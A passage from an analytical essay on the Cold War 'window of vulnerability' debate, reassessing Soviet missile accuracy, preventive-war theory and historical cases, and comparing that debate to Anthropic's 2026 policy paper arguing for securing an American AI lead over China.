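These figures come mainly from one official's collection, and Podvig could not obtain full details of the tests, but there are good reasons to trust them. One document plots the miss distances of individual SS-17 warheads and shows a CEP of about 400 meters. The CIA reached nearly the same figure for the SS-19 from its own observations in 1985, more than twenty years before Podvig's study. Soviet designers also had more reason to exaggerate their missiles' accuracy to the officials who paid for them than to conceal it.

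A more serious limitation is that the figures come from test flights, which were shorter than the flight to the American silos. The CEP would probably have been larger over the full distance, so correcting for distance would likely make the attack look less effective.

### The attack recalculated

The calculations below use the standard formula to show how much the error in the estimates mattered. Podvig did not publish these calculations. They keep Bunn and Tsipis's assumptions of a 300-meter kill radius, two warheads per silo and 75 percent reliability, and change only the CEP.

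With a CEP of 370 meters, the figure for the improved SS-18, the ratio of kill radius to CEP is 0.81, and its square is 0.66. A warhead that arrives has a 37 percent chance of destroying the silo, or 27 percent after allowing for missiles that fail. The chance that a silo survives both warheads is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53 percent, so the attack destroys 47 percent of the silos.

| CEP | Silos destroyed |
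|---|---|
| 250 m, used by Bunn and Tsipis | 72% |
| 350 m, best figure for the improved missiles | 51% |
| 370 m, improved SS-18 | 47% |
| 430 m, worst figure for the improved missiles | 38% |
| 650 m, first SS-19 | 20% |

Correcting the CEP alone therefore lowers the result almost as much as all five of Bunn and Tsipis's setbacks combined. In 1976, when Nitze published his first article, the SS-19s entering service could have destroyed only about a fifth of the silos, even if there had been enough missiles to aim two warheads at each silo.

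The results also depend on the assumed missile reliability and silo hardness. In his own model, Podvig assumes that the missiles are 85 percent reliable and that Minuteman silos can withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch instead of 2,000. The lower hardness increases the kill radius to about 325 meters, and two SS-18 warheads per silo would then destroy nearly 60 percent of the force. Podvig writes that the Soviet ICBM force "never had the capability to destroy most" of the Minuteman missiles, which seems too strong given that result. He also finds that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier, which was to destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos. His evidence does refute the claim that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 percent of the silos in the early 1980s.

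Nitze's scenario required that a Soviet strike leave the president almost no accurate missiles, so it matters whether the strike would have destroyed 50 or 60 percent of the Minuteman silos or 90 percent. If 40 to 50 percent of the silos had survived, they would have held roughly 900 to 1,100 warheads. The president could have used these against the remaining Soviet missiles without attacking cities, if the command system still worked.

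### Weaker Soviet silos

American intelligence also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos. Podvig cites American figures of 5,000 pounds per square inch and even 15,000 to 25,000. According to the Kataev papers, none exceeded 1,500, which is below the usual estimate for a Minuteman silo. In 1979 the Soviet silos looked like this:

| Hardness (pounds per square inch) | Silos | Share |
|---|---|---|
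| 1,500 | 334 | 24% |
| 900 | 284 | 20% |
| 450 | 200 | 14% |
| 150 or less | 580 | 41% |

Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike in 1979. American analysts had thought in 1978 that about 650 would survive. Their comparisons of what each side would have left after an exchange, the calculation on which Nitze had built his case, therefore overestimated both how many American silos Soviet missiles would destroy and how many Soviet silos would survive the American reply.

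U.S. intelligence agencies counted Soviet missiles much better than they judged the missiles' quality, but they had trouble forecasting warhead numbers. In 1974 they projected between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads, and Podvig cites the higher figure. In 1981 and 1982 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988 if the Soviet Union ignored SALT II. Soviet planners had decided by the early 1970s to stop at 6,200 to 6,500.

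The Soviet Union considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with 18. SALT II, the treaty that Nitze opposed, prohibited adding warheads to existing missiles. The treaty may have prevented a much larger threat to American silos, though Podvig suspects that the Soviet Union might have abandoned these designs anyway as impractical.

### What the Soviet Union was preparing for

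A country's weapons can be evidence that it wanted a first-strike capability even if they fall short of one. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not want one, pointing out that it put far more effort into surviving an attack than into making its missiles accurate.

Soviet officials called their dispute over strategy in the late 1960s and early 1970s the "small civil war". They had to choose between keeping vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly for striking first, and building a force that could retaliate. They chose multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, designed to launch within two and a half to three minutes of a nuclear attack on the silo. From 1977 to 1979 Soviet scientists exposed missile electronics and warheads to nuclear explosions, found that the electronics were a weak point, and began a costly redesign. The Soviet Union also built warning radars and satellites,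 a more automatic command system, and mobile missiles.

The Soviet Union gave accuracy a lower priority. Between 1978 and 1980, engineers flew a warhead that used radar to steer itself toward its target. The Soviet Union shelved the project in 1980, which Podvig thinks a country seeking a first strike would hardly have done. Engineers resumed work on guided warheads in 1984, with an expected CEP of 80 to 130 meters, but the Soviet Union never deployed them.

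The hardening of Soviet command and control is consistent with either deterrence or an intent to fight a nuclear war, because a country that wants to retaliate also needs commanders and missiles that survive the first attack. Team B, which had used some of the same evidence as Podvig to reach the opposite conclusion, wrote that the hardening clearly demonstrated an intent to fight, because a country content with deterrence would not need so much protection. The decision to shelve the guided warhead is more informative and supports Podvig's conclusion, because the warhead's main advantage would have been against hard targets.

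The soft silos are harder to explain on Podvig's account. More than 40 percent of Soviet silos were still hardened to 150 pounds per square inch or less in 1985, although missiles in such silos would be of little use after an American attack. Podvig attributes much of the Soviet program to inertia, cost and the need to keep rival design bureaus satisfied. If he is right, the size and shape of the missile force are weaker evidence of Soviet strategy than either side in the American debate assumed.

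### Interviews with Soviet officers

Beginning in 1990, John Hines, who had worked in the American defense bureaucracy, interviewed more than twenty former Soviet officers, analysts and missile officials. Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull wrote a study that the Pentagon had commissioned from the contractor BDM. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis, presents the interviews. The National Security Archive published the Pentagon study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, with a summary by Burr and Savranskaya (2009).

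A 1968 Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. During a 1972 exercise, briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. This evidence does not fit Team B's view that the leadership had concluded it could fight and win a nuclear war.

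The officers also doubted that a nuclear war could remain limited for long, contrary to what Nitze's scenario required. Their doctrine threatened a massive response to any nuclear use, although in practice the leaders would have decided case by case. A Soviet government with that view had little reason to believe that it could attack the American silos and then count on the president to spare Soviet cities.

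Almost all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They pointed to the MX, accurate MIRVed warheads, American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet command posts with little warning, and the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Nitze had feared that vulnerable American silos would invite a Soviet attack, but Soviet commanders saw the vulnerability as evidence of American aggression. Satellite photographs showed that the silos were poorly protected and close together, so the commanders concluded that the United States must intend to fire the missiles before an attack reached them.

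American war plans gave the Soviets some grounds for concern. According to Burr and Savranskaya, these plans consistently included an option to strike first if the United States had warning of an imminent Soviet attack. The Soviet military likewise preferred to preempt if it had warning of an American attack, though it was pessimistic about the results. Preemption remained a Soviet option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Hines concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, but Burr and Savranskaya report that American officials came to underestimate the risk of Soviet preemption in a crisis.

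According to the interviews, the defense industry, more than the military, determined how many missiles the Soviet Union built. One general recalled twelve ICBM programs running at once. When officials proposed cutting production, industry representatives objected that people would lose their jobs. This helps explain why the Soviet force kept growing after it reached rough equality with the American one. Team B had taken that growth as a sign of ambition. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that the industrialists had so much power.

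Memories recorded years later are weaker evidence than documents from the time. The men Hines interviewed had seen their country lose the Cold War and had reasons to present themselves as cautious. Hines asked them the same questions separately and compared their answers with lectures from the Soviet General Staff Academy, but he could not get access to the relevant government archives, and some errors remained. Kataev insisted that the United States had begun developing the MX in the 1960s. When Hines challenged the date, Kataev replied that Soviet intelligence had reported the name possibly as early as 1963. Kataev's notes on missile tests, written at the time, are more trustworthy than his recollections.

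### What Team B got right

Team B had good reason to distrust the NIEs. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American ICBMs, but the Soviet Union went on to build several hundred more than the United States had. In 1976 the agencies concluded that they had been underestimating Soviet military spending by about half for a decade or more. The higher figure undermined their argument that economic pressure would restrain the buildup, though it did not change the missile count, which came from satellites.

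Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that if the purpose was to find out why the official estimates had gone wrong, it made sense to ask people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. He proposed judging each side by how well it had "predicted and explained recent events". The agencies did badly by this test in the 1960s, and Team B did badly on the years that followed. Soviet missiles in those years were less accurate than projected in the estimates that Team B considered too complacent, and Soviet planners kept to a limit on warheads.

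The interviews confirm some of Team B's other claims. Hines found that Soviet leaders sought superiority because they thought a nuclear balance was stable only when one side was clearly ahead. Team B was also right that Soviet leaders did not separate deterrence from preparing to fight. A decade later, the CIA (1986) still held that the Soviet Union did not endorse mutual vulnerability as a desirable basis for stability, but acknowledged that the Soviets understood how destructive a nuclear war would be. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a defense of Team B, argues that American analysts continue to make the mistakes the panel identified, including mirror-imaging.

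Besides mirror-imaging, an analyst can make the mistake of treating a rival's war plans as proof that it wants war while regarding similar plans at home as ordinary prudence. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes's defense of the panel ten years later, discusses an American official who said that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment. Pipes welcomed the statement as a rejection of the doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

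Soviet leaders also did not act as though they thought the trend had turned in their favor. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* quotes the historian Mark Kramer, who described Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 as "full of apprehensive comments about the Soviet Union's relative power". That year was the start of the period when the Committee on the Present Danger expected Soviet confidence to peak.

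### American missiles and Soviet silos

While Americans worried about the Minuteman force, the United States was developing missiles that threatened Soviet silos more seriously. Soviet analysts calculated that by the early 1980s better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal. The MX entered service in 1986. The Trident II followed in 1990. It carried eight warheads and gave American submarines a missile accurate enough to destroy silos. Von Hippel writes that these two weapons created a window of vulnerability for Soviet silo-based ICBMs.

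The Soviet Union was in greater danger than the United States because so much of its force was on land and many of its silos were softer than American planners believed. A 1985 plan called for strengthening every silo to 1,500 pounds per square inch during the 1990s, but the Soviet Union apparently never carried it out. It relied increasingly on mobile missiles, and by 1990 it had 288 Topols, single-warhead ICBMs carried on trucks. Nitze had hoped that American rearmament would push the Soviet Union toward such weapons, but work on the Topol had begun in 1977, nine years before the MX entered service, as Soviet planners came to see how little protection a silo could give.

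## Historical studies of whether states act on temporary advantages

Even if Soviet missiles had been as accurate as Nitze feared, they would have endangered the United States only if Soviet leaders were willing to exploit them. The missiles themselves are poor evidence of that willingness, so political scientists and historians have studied what other governments did with advantages they expected to lose.

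### Why a declining state might fight

Van Evera's *Causes of War* describes several ways a window can lead to war. A declining state may attack while it still can. Less directly, it may rush its diplomacy and blunder, or give up on diplomacy because it doubts that the rising state will keep its promises once it is stronger. The rising state prefers peace for now, but it also has reason to hide its grievances until it can press them, so disputes go unsettled. Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably came from windows or from false beliefs in them.

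War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both of them better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may still fail to agree on one. To avoid war with a rival that is strong today, the rising state has to promise it concessions in later years, when the rising state will be strong enough to refuse them. The rival knows this, so it fights while it is still strong.

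In Powell's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, which can be thought of as a year. A payoff next year counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now, so the whole stream of benefits is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). State 1 is rising and State 2 is declining. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each can expect to secure by fighting in year t. State 2 prefers to fight if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

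The left side measures how much the rising state's prospects in a war improve over the next year. The right side measures what a war now would waste, and therefore what the two states preserve by staying at peace. Fighting is worthwhile when the year's shift in power is larger than that amount.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and that a war destroys 20 percent of everything at stake. State 2 has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to State 2 and 2.4 to State 1, and the war destroys the remaining 2.

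- **Fast shift.** State 1's chance of winning jumps from 30 to 70 percent next year, when fighting will be worth 5.6 to it. The left side is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64, which is more than 2. If State 2 waits, the best it can hope for is the whole benefit this year and 4.4 of the 10 from next year on, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 today. It does better by attacking and getting 5.6.
- **Slow shift.** State 1's chance rises by 4 percentage points a year for ten years. Next year fighting will be worth 2.72 to it, so the left side is 0.9 × 2.72 − 2.4 = 0.05, far below 2, and it falls further in later years. Waiting can bring State 2 about 7.5, so it stays at peace, although it will end up exactly as weak as in the first case.

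If both states are very patient and power shifts only once, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. When d is 20 percent, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. When d is 50 percent or more, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war that reached the cities would surely destroy more than half, which is one reason it mattered so much whether Soviet leaders could expect a war to stay limited.

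Powell shows that the same mechanism explains preemptive war. Suppose a state's chance of winning is higher by f if it attacks first and lower by f if its rival does. Waiting gives the rival a chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. War follows if 2f(1 − d) > d. In this sense, the missile debate's two worries, that the balance was changing and that MIRVed missiles rewarded striking first, are versions of the same problem.

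Both states in the model know the odds exactly, so better intelligence would not prevent war between them. Powell's historical example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain what Hitler wanted. But the model can only identify when an attack would benefit the attacker. Leaders may fail to notice a window, or believe there is one when there isn't.

### Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1914

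Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is probably the clearest case of a government acting because it expected to become relatively weaker. The United States had begun an enormous naval building program in 1940 and cut off most of Japan's oil in 1941. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. The window was real, but the attack led to Japan's ruin, partly because it united Americans in favor of the war.

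Germany before 1914 is harder to interpret. Russia was rearming and planned to finish around 1917. The German foreign secretary later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had some chance of winning. Germany went to war that summer. But it had passed up a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just been defeated by Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Moltke's fear helps explain why German leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914, but they did so only after an assassination and a crisis in the Balkans.

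In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), a response to the missile debate, Richard Ned Lebow was skeptical that states act on temporary advantages. He later criticized deterrence theory as "unabashedly a theory of 'opportunity'" because it assumes that adversaries are always looking for an opening. He and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders often challenge a rival out of need, because of pressure at home or fear for their country's position, even when the odds are poor. If they are right, closing a window may do little to deter a desperate government, and a government satisfied with its position may not act even if the window stays open.

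### American thinking about preventive war, 1949 to 1954

The United States had its own temporary advantage after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling weapons into harbors aboard merchant ships.

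Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) shows that many American officials expected to lose this lead soon, and that preventive war had more support among them than historians had realized. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. NSC-68, the paper Nitze had drafted that spring, rejected preventive war but warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack.

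President Eisenhower privately considered preventive war in September 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might then owe it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell describes the same mechanism, in which a state may attack because maintaining its defenses forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat, and he treats it separately from the mechanism in his main condition. Eisenhower did not act on the idea, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war.

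The advantage did affect American behavior in smaller ways. Trachtenberg argues that the United States avoided risks in late 1950, when its forces were stretched, and became more willing to escalate the Korean War in 1953, after it had rearmed. Nitze later expected the Soviet Union to behave similarly, applying pressure without going to war.

### The plans to stop the Chinese bomb, 1960 to 1964

According to one adviser, President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later described the administration's discussions of preventive action as just talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) used declassified documents to show that the administration went well beyond talk, and that Bundy was at the center of the effort.

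In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. It needed a great many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

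Robert H. Johnson of the State Department made the case against a strike. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China was unlikely to use its bombs first unless it was under serious attack. Twenty years later, Johnson criticized the window of vulnerability in "Periods of Peril".

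In April 1964 Johnson weighed the military options. Destroying the plants would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from following. But the United States might not know where all the plants were, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its program underground with better air defenses.

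On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test its first nuclear bomb was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson approved. China exploded the bomb on October 16.

In August, American intelligence analysts had wrongly concluded that China would not test before the end of the year. They thought its bomb would use plutonium and that a reactor they believed to be at Baotou could not produce enough in time. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson, relying on faulty intelligence, had said might be impossible to complete. The plant had been producing suitable uranium since January, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left it intact.

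Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear program would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. "Undoubtedly" is too strong for an attack that never took place, but the officials who expected a nuclear China to be cautious predicted its behavior better than Kennedy and Bundy did. It is less clear that their analysis is why the United States did not attack. President Johnson was also running for reelection as the candidate of peace, wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War, and had no Soviet support for a strike.

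As secretary of the navy in 1965, Nitze joined naval officers in proposing that the United States sink the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. Naval intelligence thought China was only a few years from having one, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

A state that is about to acquire nuclear weapons gives its enemies an unusually clear window to attack, because attacking becomes much more dangerous once it has them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and about 2012. Most happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in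 the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. The American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 were part of a long confrontation over inspections.

These are the main cases outside a war in Fuhrmann's account:

| Country considering a strike | Target | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1963–64 | No attack |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No attack |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | No attack |
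| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No attack, after the United States declined to help |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Osiraq reactor destroyed |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No attack, though one approved raid was close to going ahead |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No attack |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No attack, after a diplomatic agreement |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Reactor at al Kibar destroyed |

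Israel carried out both of the attacks in the table. After the first, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without it Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. Iraq and Syria each had one essential facility, so a single raid could delay the whole program, whereas China had several in 1964. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants of Iran, which had a larger and more dispersed program.

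Even the 1981 raid had mixed results. It killed eleven people and destroyed the reactor, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Saddam to begin a larger and more secret weapons program. In 1991 the United States did not bomb some Iraqi facilities because it did not know about them.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, statistically analyzed the attacks on nuclear programs that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to target a program if they had a history of violent conflict with its owner. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict, which rules out a computing error but does not test how each case was classified. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international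 condemnation did not deter attacks.

Fuhrmann's case histories seem to conflict with that last finding. Fear of the military consequences helped stop American strikes on China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation helped stop India. The statistics count attacks together with plans that a government seriously considered, so they may be better at explaining why a government starts planning than why it then holds back. A government that feels threatened enough may plan an attack despite risks that later lead it to abandon the plan.

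American restraint toward China may also be weak evidence about Soviet leaders. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, which Levy discusses in *Preventive War*, is a possible exception. Soviet behavior in 1969 is more informative. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on the border, and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy China's small nuclear force. It did not carry out the threat, though historians still disagree about how serious the threat was.

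### Soviet conduct around 1979

Nitze expected the Soviet Union to take greater risks in regional conflicts, and for a few years it did. It backed Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977. In December 1979 it sent its own army into Afghanistan, its first invasion outside Eastern Europe since the Second World War.

The timing of the interventions fits only the version of the window based on throw-weight. They happened at roughly the time one would have expected from T. K. Jones's charts. But the threat to the silos was supposed to arrive only in the early 1980s, and in those years Soviet leaders became more careful. In December 1981 the Politburo decided not to send troops into Poland even if the Solidarity movement took power. When Israel destroyed Syria's air defenses in Lebanon in 1982, the Soviet Union stayed out of the fighting, although it later sent Syria new missiles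 with Soviet crews.

The Politburo also hesitated over Afghanistan. In March 1979 it refused the Afghan government's requests for troops, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko warned that an invasion would undo years of work on détente. It changed its mind after Hafizullah Amin seized power in September and Soviet leaders came to fear that he would turn to the United States. By December détente was failing anyway, so they had less to lose. As far as the records show, they considered the situation in Afghanistan and relations with the West, and there is no evidence in those records that new missiles had made them confident.

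The missiles' effect on the earlier interventions is hard to isolate. The collapse of the Portuguese empire created the opening in Angola, and Congress prohibited covert American aid there soon after the defeat in Vietnam. Gray wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that Soviet authors judged the world by a broad "correlation of forces" and not by the strategic balance alone. That correlation would have included American reluctance to intervene as well as Soviet missiles. Rough nuclear equality may have contributed to Soviet confidence in the 1970s, but a further gain in accuracy did not visibly add to it.

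### Does nuclear superiority help in a crisis?

Nitze also assumed that the side with the stronger nuclear force would get its way in a confrontation. Kroenig (2013) defends a version of this view. He argues that in a nuclear crisis, each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. The side with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a war, so it can tolerate more risk and tends to win. Nitze had reasoned in much the same way in his dispute with Harold Brown over casualty estimates.

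Kroenig tested the theory on 52 observations from about twenty crises between nuclear powers, each pairing one state with one opponent. States with larger arsenals won more often. According to the abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, the result holds after controlling for conventional military power and for how states select themselves into crises. A later book chapter by Kroenig, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

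Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", also published in 2013. They studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behavior or face military force. Threats from nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that targets doubt nuclear threats because nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory and using them to punish a refusal would have severe consequences for the state that used them.

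The two studies include different cases and define success differently. Kroenig includes only crises between nuclear powers, and a state can win one by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann include threats by and against states without nuclear weapons, and a threat succeeds only if the target gives in. Between 1958 and 1961, for example, Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave Berlin, but they stayed. This is a victory for the United States, which had the larger arsenal, by Kroenig's standard and a nuclear power's failed threat by Sechser and Fuhrmann's. Both results could be correct if superiority helps a state resist demands but does little to help it impose them. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) centers its case against seeking superiority on this distinction between deterrence and compellence.

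*Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that the effect he reported disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and modeling the outcomes. It also found that his analysis greatly understated the uncertainty. The 52 observations are not independent, since one state's victory usually means its opponent's defeat, and a crisis with several participants supplies several observations. The paper found more support for the importance of an assured second strike than for superiority. Throughout the supposed window, the United States could have retaliated from submarines even if its silos had been destroyed.

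The disagreement may have no general resolution. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises work in different ways, which would help explain why the results change with the method and the choice of cases. Even Kroenig's finding bears only indirectly on Nitze's argument, because Kroenig compared the sizes of whole arsenals, while the window of vulnerability concerned a particular advantage in attacking missile silos.

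### How the choice of cases limits the evidence

Van Evera's nine wars show that windows, real or imagined, can contribute to war, but they cannot show how often. Nine wars from 20 windows in the period would make windows very dangerous, while nine from 200 would mean that more than 95 percent passed without a war. There is no agreed list of windows, because a government that ignores an opportunity may leave no record of having noticed it. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* says only that shifts in power have sometimes led to war.

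How many wars count as preventive also depends on the definition. Levy limits preventive war to a military response to an unfavorable shift in relative military power. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive, since most wars have several causes. Other writers include any action to forestall a serious danger, so their lists are longer.

Historians can find abandoned plans mainly where archives are open. Burr and Richelson could follow the American debate about China almost meeting by meeting, although key papers were still secret more than thirty years later. Records of comparable Soviet discussions in 1969 are much less accessible, so a study may make the United States look unusually ready to consider an attack merely because more of its records are available.

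States also choose which crises to enter. A weaker state will usually avoid a confrontation unless it cares a great deal about the issue, and that determination helps it once the crisis begins. Crisis outcomes can therefore hide a real advantage of superiority. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but neither data set can record a concession that a government makes quietly to avoid a crisis, which was the kind of Soviet gain Nitze feared most.

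None of these cases closely resembles his scenario. The targets of actual preventive strikes had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union of the early 1950s could barely reach the United States. No government has decided whether to attack a large rival while believing that it could destroy most of the rival's land-based missiles but that thousands of warheads at sea would survive.

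## Policy arguments that an AI lead must be secured now

Most Americans who argue that their country must secure its lead in AI want to keep advanced chips out of China. Their case resembles the Committee on the Present Danger's campaign for new missiles more than the 1963 plans to bomb Chinese nuclear sites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this case in full in *2028*, a policy paper it published on May 14, 2026. The paper describes two ways the world could look in 2028, when Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. The company compares that level of intelligence to a country of geniuses in a data center.

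In the first scenario, the United States tightens its controls. In 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing, and democracies use the time to set rules for the technology. In the second, the United States takes no further action. Chinese models are a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads abroad. The Chinese Communist Party uses AI for surveillance and hacking on a scale that human staff could never manage.

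### Two gaps, in chips and in models

Anyone who claims there is a window must first show that a gap exists, and Anthropic describes two. The gap in compute is very large. One analysis it cites projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimates that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Anthropic says American models are "at least several months" ahead.

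Anthropic attributes the narrower gap between American and Chinese models, compared with the gap in compute, to two workarounds. It says Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them in data centers outside China. It says they also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic expects that if the United States stopped both practices, the gap between the models would widen toward the level the compute gap implies.

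The production figures do not establish this, because they compare the output of two companies, and Chinese labs train on whatever chips they can get, including Nvidia's. The forecast also depends on how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation and how much from their own researchers, whom Anthropic calls world-class.

### What a lead would bring

Anthropic argues that a lead in AI can quickly be turned into gain. It expects governments to field new military uses of AI "in weeks, not years", and it expects the lead to produce further leads in chips, biotechnology and materials. Its main example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party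 would have been the first to use it and could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic cites what the Chinese government already does with AI as evidence that China would exploit an advantage. The government censors speech, monitors the population of Xinjiang, hacks foreign companies and buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is better evidence than Nitze had, since he had to infer Soviet intentions largely from military doctrine and the weapons themselves. It is strongest on repression and espionage, and weaker on whether China would try to coerce the United States.

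The United States would exploit its lead too. Anthropic expects American AI to attract allies and customers, and the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing in talks on AI safety and trade. In terms of the missile debate, the paper describes a window of opportunity for the United States and warns of a window of vulnerability if the opportunity passes.

### Why 2026

Anthropic thinks we will probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity for American AI". Yet it also writes that the American lead in compute, the input it considers decisive, appears to be widening and that Chinese chipmakers show little sign of catching up. If so, the urgency has to come from two other beliefs, that transformative AI will exist by 2028 and that Washington may leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Someone who rejects the first belief has much less reason to hurry.

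In the bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028, about the same gap that Anthropic estimated in May 2026. The scenario is alarming because of how powerful AI would be by then. The case therefore depends more on the forecast of transformative AI than on China gaining ground.

Anthropic describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race that one side wins for good. This position is more modest than the claim that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. It also makes the deadline harder to defend, because a country that falls behind in a continuing contest can catch up later. Anthropic answers that a lead tends to grow. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI models increasingly do the research that produces their successors. If this loop is strong enough, one side could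 still gain a nearly permanent lead.

### Earlier versions and their dates

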